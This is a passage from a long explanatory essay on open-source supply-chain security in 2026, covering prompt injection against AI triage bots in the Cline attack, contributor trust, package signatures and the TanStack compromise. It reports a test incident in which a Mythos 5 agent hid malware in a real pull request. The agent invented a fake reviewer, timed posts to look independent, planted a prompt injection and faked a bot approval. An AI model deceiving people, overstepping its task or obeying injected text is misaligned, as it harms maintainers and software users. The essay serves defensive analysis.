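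Other campaigns in 2026 were far larger. On 18 May attackers pushed more than 5,700 malicious commits to over 5,500 repositories within six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in 'Megalodon' Supply Chain Attack*. In November TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. According to Google Cloud, a group called TeamPCP compromised packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub from February to May, in some cases by abusing the privileged pull request event.

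AI may also be making ordinary flaws more common indirectly, even in projects that don't run an AI bot. A misconfiguration disclosed in June appeared in thousands of repositories, and a free GitHub account was enough to exploit it. UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* attributes the misconfiguration to developers copying workflow templates they don't fully understand, often with help from AI assistants that reproduce the same insecure patterns.

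### What the bot adds

Attacks that move from a minor workflow to a published release predate AI triage bots. In December 2024 attackers exploited a workflow flaw at Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision software, got into its build process and published malicious packages on PyPI. Snyk sees the same structure in the Cline attack. Attackers can also reach the build cache without a bot. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how an ordinary flaw in a workflow of the web framework Angular gave access to the build cache, even though that workflow had a read-only token and used no secrets.

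Khan and Snyk accept that the parts of the Cline attack were well known, but they consider the entry point new. Khan argues that bots with powerful tools give strangers easy access to systems that attackers previously had to reach through a code contribution, a compromised maintainer or a more traditional attack on the build process. The September campaign weakens the claim that this ease is new, because anyone with a GitHub account could attempt that attack too, by posting an issue or a comment.

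A better argument for novelty is how maintainers can fix the two kinds of flaw. If a script pastes an issue's title into a command, the maintainer can rewrite the script to pass the title as a separate value, which the shell treats as plain data whatever it contains. A scanner can look for the dangerous pattern in the workflow file, and GitHub can block some common versions of it by default, as it did in June 2026.

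No such rewrite exists for a language model. Google's issue bot passed the title and text as separate values, which protected the shell, but Daelman points out that the model still read the attacker's words and acted on them. Hamsen and colleagues recommend putting a stranger's text in a file for the model to read instead of in the prompt. That may help somewhat, but Daelman found that Claude could leak a privileged token even when it fetched the text itself. Guan argues that the injected text is "not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process". A filter that removed everything that could influence the bot would also remove the report it was supposed to read.

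A bot therefore adds to a project's risks even if its maintainers have fixed every conventional flaw. They can't establish that it is safe just by checking how its workflow handles text, because the outcome also depends on the model. But this new difficulty affects only the first step of an attack. A read-only token, a cache the bot can't change and a credential it can't reach give the same protection whether the attacker manipulated a model or injected shell commands. At Datadog, the repository's rules limited the damage from a shell attack, and they would have done the same if a bot had been manipulated.

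A model is also a less dependable target than a vulnerable script, which runs the attacker's command every time. The model may refuse and report the attempt to the maintainers. An attacker who could use either would often do better with the script, which may be why large campaigns still concentrate on ordinary flaws. GitHub says that many supply-chain attacks start with a search for exploitable workflows. As projects fix those workflows and add more bots, attackers could target models more often.

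### The routes side by side

The table sets the Cline attack beside crossenv, event-stream and xz-utils, on the assumption that its attacker did get in through the bot.

| | Typosquatting (crossenv) | event-stream | xz-utils | AI maintainer bot (Cline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is trusted | A familiar-looking name | A volunteer who offers to take over | A colleague with a long record of good work | A bot's handling of strangers' text, and the files it shares with a release workflow |
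| Access needed | A registry account | Publishing rights, which the owner gave away | Release rights, earned in stages | A GitHub account |
| Time to prepare | Little | An email and at most a few days | Almost 28 months | Possibly less than a day to steal the token |
| Traces left | Public packages under a disposable account | Emails, and releases under one name | Years of public emails and code | An issue, workflow logs and a release with no attestation |
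| Who can notice | Users who check the name, and the registry | Users who look into a new dependency | Anyone who investigates odd behaviour or compares the archive with the source | Anyone who reads the workflow logs or monitors releases |
| Time until someone noticed the harmful code | 13 days | About ten weeks | 33 days | 14 minutes |
| How far harm spreads | People who get the name wrong, at most 50 here | Everyone who installs the package, though the code targeted one wallet | Potentially a very large number of servers, in fact mostly test systems | Everyone who installs or updates the package, about 4,000 downloads here |

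The 14 minutes make the bot route look much easier to detect than it is. This attacker published by hand from a user account, which looked nothing like the project's normal releases. An attacker who controls the release workflow can make a malicious release look normal. Microsoft found 32 tampered Red Hat packages on npm that carried authentic provenance signatures, because the attackers had published them through the project's own workflow. Automatic monitoring of new releases has also improved since event-stream, so part of the difference between the columns is due to the attacks' different dates. If the token was stolen on 27 January, the thief also had it for almost three weeks before using it.

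The preparation times aren't fully comparable either. The Cline attacker could use Aikido's public description of the flaw and perhaps Khan's tool, whereas whoever ran the Jia Tan account had to earn a maintainer's trust. The xz attacker also gained a maintainer's authority over both the source and the releases, while the Cline attacker had only a token that stopped working as soon as the project revoked the right one.

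An attacker who fails to mislead a bot also loses far less than the xz attacker did. They lose one issue and perhaps one account, and can try the next project immediately. Typosquatters have the same advantage, and so did whoever posted to 61 repositories in September. The bot route also offers access to a real package, which a typosquatter never gets, but it works only where a bot is open to strangers and has some connection to a release.

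How far the harm spreads depends more on the package than on the route. A harmful release of an obscure package would have reached almost nobody, however the thief got the token to publish it. Snyk's worst case for Cline involves the editor extension, which many developers allow to update itself. A harmful version could have reached them without their running an install command.

The evidence is also stronger for some columns than for others. Attackers have used typosquatting thousands of times, so crossenv is one example of a well-known practice, while the bot column describes a single incident whose first step nobody has proved. The settings in that column date from early 2026, before GitHub restricted the cache. The most similar older case may be Homebrew's merge bot, which the table leaves out because no attacker used it. A single correction to the code would have fixed that vulnerability,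 though.

Attackers can also combine the routes. Once the token had leaked, the Cline attack was ordinary credential theft, and it would have worked the same way with a token stolen from a maintainer's laptop. A patient contributor like Jia Tan could get a review bot to approve a malicious change by describing it persuasively, then rely on a busy maintainer to merge it. That attack would leave a long record of apparently honest work and need no stolen credential.

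## Whom maintainers can trust when contributors may be machines

Maintainers don't have time to check every contribution equally closely, so they also consider what they know about the contributor. Building a good reputation used to take a lot of skilled work. AI agents can now do much of that work with little human effort. In July 2026, one agent invented a second person to vouch for its harmful code.

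### How contributors earn trust

A newcomer to a project usually begins with a bug report or a small fix. If her work is good, the maintainers get to know her name, and she may start to review other people's changes. Later they may let her merge code and eventually publish releases. There is no standard timetable. Jia Tan published a first xz release about 17 months after sending a first patch, while right9ctrl got the right to publish event-stream by email.

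Some communities have formalized parts of this process. GitHub cites the Linux kernel, where contributors sign off their patches under a certificate introduced in 2004, and Drupal, a website-building system that credits people for their work. Most projects rely on the maintainers' impressions.

AI makes it harder to judge a contributor's effort, competence and accountability, as Robles and German (2026) argue in *You can contribute if you*. Effort was the simplest of these signals. Mitchell Hashimoto, who leads the terminal program Ghostty, writes in *Vouch* that effort filtered contributors well enough for his projects for over 20 years, until AI tools arrived.

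Maintainers quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) said that errors in a newcomer's first pull request showed them where the person was confused, so they could help. When a model writes the patch, the errors no longer show where the contributor is confused.

An agent can also build a record of accepted contributions. In February 2026, an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, to offer its help, citing at least six merged pull requests at OpenClaw. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that such "reputation farming" could be a step toward supply-chain attacks, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Kai Gritun said it was an AI agent, but an agent posing as a person could have cited the same record.

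Putting pressure on maintainers also takes less human effort now. In the same month, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that an AI agent had submitted for an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. The agent then published a blog post attacking him for rejecting it (Willison 2026). In the xz attack, a person presumably had to write the complaints that wore Lasse Collin down.

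Even with AI, building an account with a three-year record of good work takes three years, but one operator could now run many such accounts at once.

### An invented reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In late July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

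Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These counts don't establish which model is more dangerous, because AISI hasn't shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a few connected chains of events rather than separate attacks.

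In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything related to its task. It wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulated network by tampering with myNetwork, a real network scanner on GitHub. It opened a pull request that combined a genuine bug fix with hidden malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have reached other developers and anyone who installed a later release.

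Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had found the project while looking for open-source work to help him get an internship, posted a warning that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied this, rewrote the change and created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. "Brandt" wrote that she had reviewed the code herself and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked her for the "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, shows that the agent timed the second post to avoid looking coordinated.

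Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Both checks supported his original view. The maintainer then refused the change for security reasons. The agent had spent about 34 hours on the attempt.

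AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, conditions the public doesn't get. In some runs it had also supplied the wrong task prompt, which made the agents believe they could succeed only by going beyond the test. But agents with the right prompt sometimes behaved the same way, so that error can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people. Schneier read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in their rules without breaking any.

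AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often maintainers will meet such an agent by accident. It is more useful for judging what an attacker could do deliberately, since an attacker would give the agent internet access and openly ask it to deceive people, and the misuse filters would be the main obstacle.

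AISI later replayed the attack with simulated tools. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 additions. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

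Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though it may have suspected that it was being tested. Asking an agent whether its contribution is harmless is therefore a poor check, even if the agent answers truthfully.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. As one reason, it cited an instruction file for Claude in the repository, which it took as a sign that an AI agent ran the project. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a person who uses a coding assistant would have the same file.

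### Whether a bot's approval should count

Demir, a student, used Claude as a reviewer at myNetwork, and it gave him some support when two apparently experienced engineers both said he was wrong. A review bot in the repository might have flagged the malware earlier, without relying on an outsider to come across it and become suspicious.

The bot would also have been a target. To manipulate the maintainer's coding assistant, the agent hid a prompt injection in an issue on another of his projects. It also left a fake bot message saying the pull request had been approved and only needed merging. A review bot that read the whole discussion would have seen Brandt's endorsement too. The agent replaced its malware twice after people objected, much as the model in the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues revised its descriptions after each rejection. If a bot had approved this version, the maintainer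 would have had three apparently independent opinions against Demir's.

Some projects require a second person to approve each change. An attacker then has to deceive two people, and both can be asked later why they agreed. A bot's approval provides much less protection, because the bot can't be held accountable for its decision and an attacker can practice deceiving it beforehand, which isn't possible with a human colleague.

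Approvals from strangers were a nuisance before AI agents arrived. GitHub (2021) let maintainers limit who could approve a pull request, because spam approvals had become common. That setting keeps an invented reviewer's approval from counting formally, but "Brandt" was trying to influence the maintainer's own decision and needed only an ordinary comment for that.

Projects have only begun to write rules about AI reviews. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) examined 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from very popular GitHub repositories, and found that 27.8% banned AI from communication such as comments and code reviews. Those bans mainly cover what contributors post, so they don't settle how much a maintainer should trust the project's own bot.

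The best argument for counting a bot's approval is that many projects have only one maintainer. Requiring a second person's approval would stop their work, and an AI review is better than none. Homebrew's exception for its lead maintainers' pull requests seems a reasonable compromise, because the bot checks the work of someone the project already trusts. A bot's approval shouldn't replace a person's when the change comes from a stranger, though its objection is a good reason to wait.

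### Disclosure rules and bans

Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually has conditions: 67.3% call for a person to understand, test or otherwise take charge of the work, and 43.4% state that the human contributor is responsible for it.

Almost half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, but the rules conflict, so a contributor who follows one project's rules may unknowingly break another's. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, asks for a note in the pull request and rejects changes if it suspects undisclosed use. The Python project appreciates disclosure but doesn't require it. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove any tag naming an AI as co-author and to take responsibility for every line.

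Disclosure helps a maintainer decide where to look more carefully and whom to question. But it depends on contributors being honest, and the agent at myNetwork posed as a person throughout.

Bans have the same weakness. The Zig programming language project accepts no text or code from language models, and the video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI tools for all contributions. Other projects allow AI assistance but reject agents that work unsupervised. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for such agents to remove the project from their list of targets, which works only if they read the file and obey it. A ban still gives maintainers a reason to close a suspicious pull request without arguing about its merits.

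Closing pull requests quickly is the most common response to low-quality AI work, accounting for 91 of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found in the policies. Banning users (39) and disallowing autonomous agents (26) are the next most common.

There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, because projects with attentive reviewers may be more likely to write one. The policies are also new. Of 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers have already revised about half of them.

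### Limits on who may contribute

GitHub has given maintainers stronger controls in 2026. In February, it let them turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has already given access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Two weeks later, it let projects restrict new issues to collaborators too (Visual Studio Magazine, *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only*, 2026). This setting would also stop a stranger from starting a triage bot by opening an issue, as Cline's attacker probably did.

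Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, told GitHub that the limit had made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew said the limit kept contributions at a level the maintainers could handle. GitHub, which made the feature, chose these favourable accounts. Both concern workload, and nobody has shown that the limits stop attacks.

Ghostty uses Hashimoto's Vouch system, in which a newcomer needs a maintainer's approval before sending code. The newcomer applies by filling in a template in their own words, without AI. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been approved. People who had contributed before the system began also had to apply. Maintainers can also denounce someone, which blocks that person from then on.

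Vouching makes trust explicit, but a maintainer still has to decide based on a short application that a model could have written. Projects can also adopt each other's lists, which saves work but spreads mistakes. Kai Gritun tried to use a record at OpenClaw to gain trust at PouchDB, and a shared list could make that transfer automatic. A mistaken denunciation of an honest person could likewise spread from project to project.

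GitHub plans to exempt some contributors from its limits automatically, perhaps based on account age or an earlier merged pull request, both of which an agent can acquire. Gupta, in *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code*, argues that account age and other users' support are weak evidence, and that a secure login tied to a verified identity would be better. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) also recommends stricter checks when someone creates an account, though WorkOS sells login software.

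An identity check would mainly limit how many people one attacker can pretend to be. It would have made it harder to invent Lena Brandt, or the correspondents who pressed Collin to hand over control of xz. It wouldn't expose a patient attacker who used a real name, or one whose employer could supply convincing identity documents. Hora and colleagues found ten kinds of countermeasure in the policies they studied, but none was an identity check, so those policies provide no record of how one works in practice.

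Their list covers measures against bad submissions, so it doesn't include slower promotion to release rights either. A one-year waiting period would not have delayed Jia Tan. A longer one would be harder on a human attacker, but an agent could do useful work on dozens of projects while it waited. Requiring a second maintainer to agree to each promotion might help more, since an attacker would then have to win over someone less desperate for help.

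The table applies each response to the agent at myNetwork and to a patient attacker like Jia Tan.

| Response | Agent at myNetwork | Patient attacker | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | No effect, because it lied | No effect | People who admit using AI and meet suspicion |
| Ban on AI-written code | Grounds for closing the pull request, if anyone suspected AI | No effect on code written by hand | Anyone who works with AI |
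| Limit on open pull requests | No effect, because it needed only one | No effect | Very active outsiders |
| Vouching | Stopped, unless a maintainer vouched for it | Probably vouched for early | Every newcomer |
| Collaborators only | Stopped | Has to gain access some other way first | Every outsider |
| Identity check | Probably stopped | Passes with a real or well-forged identity | People who use pseudonyms |
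| Slower promotion | No effect, because it wanted a merge and not a role | Delayed | Reliable volunteers, and maintainers who need them |

### Who gets shut out

The measures most likely to have stopped the agent also keep out honest strangers like Demir, who had no standing at myNetwork and was there to build up his own record. If the project had let only collaborators take part, the agent couldn't have opened its pull request, but Demir couldn't have warned anyone about a malicious change that arrived some other way. Outsiders also found the harmful code in event-stream and xz.

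Newcomers are already having a harder time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research on 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18.18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. A maintainer quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* said the project had blocked contributors in 2026 for the first time in its ten years. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) asks where future maintainers will come from if projects close the path from user to contributor. One developer called GitHub's February settings "anti-OSS" (against open-source software), though others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse outside work.

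Some people who rely on AI make useful contributions. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that many of the first-time pull requests merged at OpenClaw came from non-developers who had a specific problem, used an agent to draft a fix and finished it with a maintainer's help. Zig's policy would have excluded all of these contributors.

A project that required identity documents would lose some contributors who use pseudonyms because they live under hostile governments, have been harassed or don't want an employer to know about their hobby. Many pseudonymous contributors have done good work for years. The project would also have to protect the documents it collected.

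A project can limit who submits code and still discuss changes with everyone else. PocketBase, a small database server, accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators, but it invites others to open an issue or discussion with a link to their own copy of the code, which the maintainers can look at if they want the change. Some projects also reserve their easiest issues for people working without AI, so that beginners still have something to learn on.

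### Help for overloaded maintainers

All of these rules give maintainers more to enforce, and many are already short of time. One maintainer in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* said that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. Exhaustion is also a security problem. Both Tarr and Collin gave control to a stranger when they had little time or energy left for their projects.

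Money can help, depending on what it pays for. According to GitHub, the curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports multiplied, each of which took hours to check. Geerling, in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, quotes a complaint from the curl project that people who sent such reports rarely helped to improve the program. The payments had attracted more work for reviewers. Paying maintainers or reviewers for their time would add reviewing capacity, which is scarce.

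Funding can also make a project less dependent on one person. Hashimoto transferred Ghostty's name and trademarks to Hack Club, a non-profit that publishes the project's accounts. He still has the final say on every decision, so the transfer doesn't by itself add a second reviewer. But he describes it as preparation for a time when the project no longer depends on him. He also can no longer give the name away the way Tarr gave away event-stream.

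Shared maintenance addresses the shortage more directly. Companies that depend on a project can assign employees to it, as Tarr suggested in 2018. Microsoft and the software company Uno Platform now maintain the graphics library SkiaSharp together, according to Visual Studio Magazine. These employees have known employers and colleagues, so the maintainer can judge them by more than an account's posts, and they are harder to fake than a GitHub account. But employees can be dishonest, and a company may favour the features it needs.

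GitHub suggests that maintainers could also find help among people who have sorted issues well or improved the documentation. These people have shown that they understand a project, even if they have written little code, and GitHub wants to make their work more visible. WordPress already credits people for testing and community support. An agent could farm this kind of credit too, so it is a reason to get to know someone better, but not enough to give them authority. Collin needed a colleague he could consult about Jia Tan, but nobody else was offering to share the work.

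## What package signatures prove and what they miss

Someone who installs a package usually can't judge the people who wrote it, but she can check evidence that comes with the file, such as a signature or a record of where it was built. A missing build record helped expose the unauthorised Cline release. Less than three months later, attackers used TanStack's own release workflow to publish 84 harmful versions of its packages, so those versions had genuine build records.

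### Who signs what

A digital signature ties a file to a key. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe.

In the oldest arrangement, a maintainer signs releases with a private key and publishes the matching public key so that users can check the signatures. Maven Central, a registry for Java, still requires such a signature on every file, according to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). Users have to find the right public key, and maintainers have to protect the private key for years. *signing is for the bad days* (2026) describes a common weakness in which a project keeps its only key online so that workflows can sign releases, which lets anyone who breaks into the build machine sign whatever they like. PyPI stopped accepting these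 signatures in May 2023.

A registry can also sign packages itself, as npm does. Its signature shows that the download matches what somebody uploaded, which protects users from a tampered mirror. It doesn't show who uploaded the package, so a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a legitimate one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Signatures from Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora cover more, because the distributions build packages on their own machines from source that a vetted packager uploaded.

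Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. To sign a package, a workflow sends Sigstore a short-lived identity token from GitHub and receives a certificate that soon expires. The certificate lists the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. A public log records the signature, so a project can look for signatures it didn't make.

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token in place of a stored password. The maintainers tell the registry once which workflow may publish. Anyone who controls that workflow can then publish, and the registry has to identify the right repository. Zorz reported in October 2026, in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, that anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name could have published to the affected packages, because npm had tied the permission to the repository's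 name instead of its permanent ID. npm now cancels a new permission if nobody publishes with it within 48 hours, according to Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*. It also refuses releases from workflows triggered by issue comments.

On npm, a provenance attestation records the source repository, the commit and the build workflow. PyPI's usual attestation identifies only the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. Users can compare either attestation with the project they meant to install.

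### Levels for builds and source code

The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how far users can rely on such records. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches this level, according to SLSA. An attacker can't obtain such a record for a repository they have no control over.

Build Level 3 adds isolation. One build must not be able to tamper with another's cache, and a build's own steps must not be able to access the identity that signs the provenance. This makes it hard for someone who influences a build to falsify its provenance. On GitHub, projects can currently reach this level by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but they must then trust whoever controls it.

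SLSA's build levels cover only the path from source code to package. Its Source Track, part of version 1.2, covers how a commit got into the source: whether the branch was protected, whether the required reviews took place, and which accounts took part. A company can refuse any package that lacks either kind of record.

### Rebuilding a package to check it

Provenance is only the build service's own account of how it built the package. To check it independently, someone else can build the package from the public source and compare the result with the published file. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce an identical file.

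The person checking also has to know which source, tools and instructions the project used. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tested how often public information is enough by trying to rebuild 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, the Rust registry. They had excluded packages with no link to a public repository, and they ignored differences that couldn't affect how the program runs, such as timestamps and documentation.

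Among packages without provenance, researchers could confirm about 65% on crates.io but only 32% on PyPI and 27% on npm. Many attempts failed before they could compare any files, often because they couldn't identify the right commit. When the files differed, the causes they found were mostly harmless, such as a newer version of a build tool or a file that the release workflow had generated. Mismatches are therefore too common to be treated as a sign of tampering on their own.

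Using the commit recorded in a package's provenance, instead of guessing it, raised the share of confirmed packages by only 3.6 percentage points at most. Projects that publish provenance did much better than others, but mainly because their builds were more orderly. Some provenance records listed the wrong commit because the workflow had changed the source after it started.

Rebuilding a package from its repository can expose code that somebody added to the package but not to the repository. If harmful code is already in the repository, the rebuilt package will contain it too.

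### TanStack: genuine records for harmful packages

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Its *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) gives a detailed UTC timeline of the attack on 11 May 2026.

Late that morning a stranger opened a pull request. The project's ordinary test workflow waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. Another workflow, which measured package sizes, used the privileged `pull_request_target` event and ran the stranger's code without waiting for approval. The workflow's author had tried to make this safe by limiting the job to read-only permissions, but that limit didn't apply to the build cache. By 11:29 the job had saved tampered files there. Two minutes later the attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

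The tampered files lay unused for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the files from the cache. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. But the attacker's code was already running inside the workflow and used the workflow's identity to publish directly to npm. A second merge a minute after the first had the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published two harmful versions of each of 42 packages, 84 in all, without stealing an npm password or token.

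The harmful versions collected credentials from the machines that installed them and used any npm access they found to tamper with more packages. SLSA reports that the attack spread to more than 170 packages. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), rates it 9.6 out of 10 for severity. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

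An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. It couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. It deprecated them and waited for npm to act. Linsley thinks the project was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

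The postmortem traces the attack to conventional workflow flaws, not to an AI bot. The only sign of AI was a commit that the attacker had falsely labeled with the name "claude" and an invented address.

The provenance attestations were valid and accurately named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. Several reports said the attestations met Build Level 3, but SLSA replied that they met only Level 2, and that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the attack by isolating the cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but its argument is sound, because the attack depended on a shared cache and a signing identity that the build could access. GitHub's June 2026 restriction on the cache should also block this attack route by default.

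SLSA acknowledges that its levels don't cover the unsafe workflow setting that let the attacker in. A user who checked that the packages came from the expected workflow would have found nothing wrong. An alert for packages published during a failed workflow run would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard provenance verification tools don't check whether the run succeeded.

Other attackers have published through a project's own workflow, as with the tampered Red Hat packages. In npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had released through the projects' own trusted publishers. These presumably include TanStack's 84, so one attack would account for most of the total. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, September 2026) reported another compromised npm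 package with valid provenance.

### Five attacks and what the checks would have found

npm introduced provenance in April 2023, so the entries for crossenv and event-stream describe what today's checks would probably have found.

| | Signature | Provenance attestation | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting (crossenv) | Valid, from the registry | Missing, or valid for the attacker's repository. Informative only to a user who knows the right one | Uninformative if the attacker published matching source |
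| event-stream | Valid, from the registry | Could have been valid, because the new maintainer had the right to publish | Uninformative if the attacker published matching source |
| xz-utils | Valid, from Jia Tan | Missing, as for earlier releases, so uninformative | Informative, because the archive contained a script that the repository didn't |
| Cline | Valid, from the registry | Missing and informative, because earlier releases had one | Informative, because the source had no such installation script |
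| TanStack | Valid, from the registry | Valid and misleading | Informative, because a clean build wouldn't contain the attacker's code |

The signature would have been valid in all five cases, because the registry or an authorised person signed what the attacker had supplied. The attestation gave a useful warning only at Cline, where the attacker had published by hand.

A rule that every release archive must come from a public workflow might have helped in the xz case. Jia Tan could still have changed the workflow or put the extra script in the repository, but either change would have been easier for others to notice, though someone would still have had to read it.

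Attestations can also help investigators after an attack. The Ultralytics attackers first published packages through the project's own workflow, with valid attestations. They later used a leaked token to upload more packages, which had no attestations. Nesbitt explains that this difference let investigators separate the two sets of releases.

### What an attestation leaves out about a bot

An attestation records where a package was built, but not whether text from a stranger influenced the build or the code that went into it.

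For example, a stranger's issue could lead a bot to write a subtly harmful fix. A review bot might approve it because the description is persuasive, and a busy maintainer might merge it. The release workflow would then build exactly what is in the repository. The provenance would be valid at any SLSA build level, a rebuild would match the released package, and the source record of the required review would be accurate.

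If the stranger instead got a bot to leave a tampered file in a cache that the release workflow used, the package could look just like TanStack's. A Level 3 build service would stop that attack but not the first one, in which nothing goes wrong during the build. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI agents, whose provenance can show where they came from and how they were built, but not why they act as they do.

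The attestation may name the commit, which leads an investigator to the pull request and perhaps to the issue that started the bot. The investigator would need the bot's logs to learn what it had read.

### Recording what AI did

Some researchers want to extend these records to cover the writing of the code. According to *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), existing attestations cover build and release steps but not the AI-assisted work before them. The paper proposes storing a record of that work on a blockchain so that others can detect later changes to it, but acknowledges that someone could falsify the record before storing it. There is also a draft specification called Agent Trace, which *Agentic process evidence* (2026) dates to January 2026.

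The simplest record of AI authorship is a line in the commit message that names the tool. These lines are unreliable because they can be missing or false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that couldn't estimate how much code agents had written in commits without the line. Anyone can also add a false name, as TanStack's attacker did.

Even an accurate label may help less as AI use spreads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers were poor at recognising machine-generated code. When told that code was generated, they checked it more and repaired it better, though with more mental effort. Reviewers who see the label on almost every change may stop noticing it, and some projects are probably close to that point.

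A full log of the agent's work contains more detail. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked session logs to each commit. When an AI wrote readable summaries of the logs, it shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions, so a project that keeps only summaries may lose what an investigator needs. The project also treated the person directing the agent as the author of the code, so someone else had to review it. An open-source project with a second maintainer could adopt that rule without new software.

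*Assay* (2026) proposes a better record of approvals. It ties each review to a fingerprint of the exact code reviewed and its dependencies, so the approval lapses if either changes. Ordinary program code enforces the rules against self-approval and unreviewed merges, so a stranger can't argue for an exception. This would help with tools like PyTorch's mergedog, which can add a commit from Claude after a maintainer has approved the pull request. The record wouldn't show that a persuasive description had misled the reviewer.

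The most useful thing to record about an AI maintainer bot may be what it read before it acted. A maintainer could then find and re-review any change in a release that a bot wrote or approved after reading a stranger's comment. The record wouldn't show whether the comment influenced the bot, and nearly every triage bot reads strangers' comments, so a simple warning would appear too often to be useful.

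### A person's approval before release

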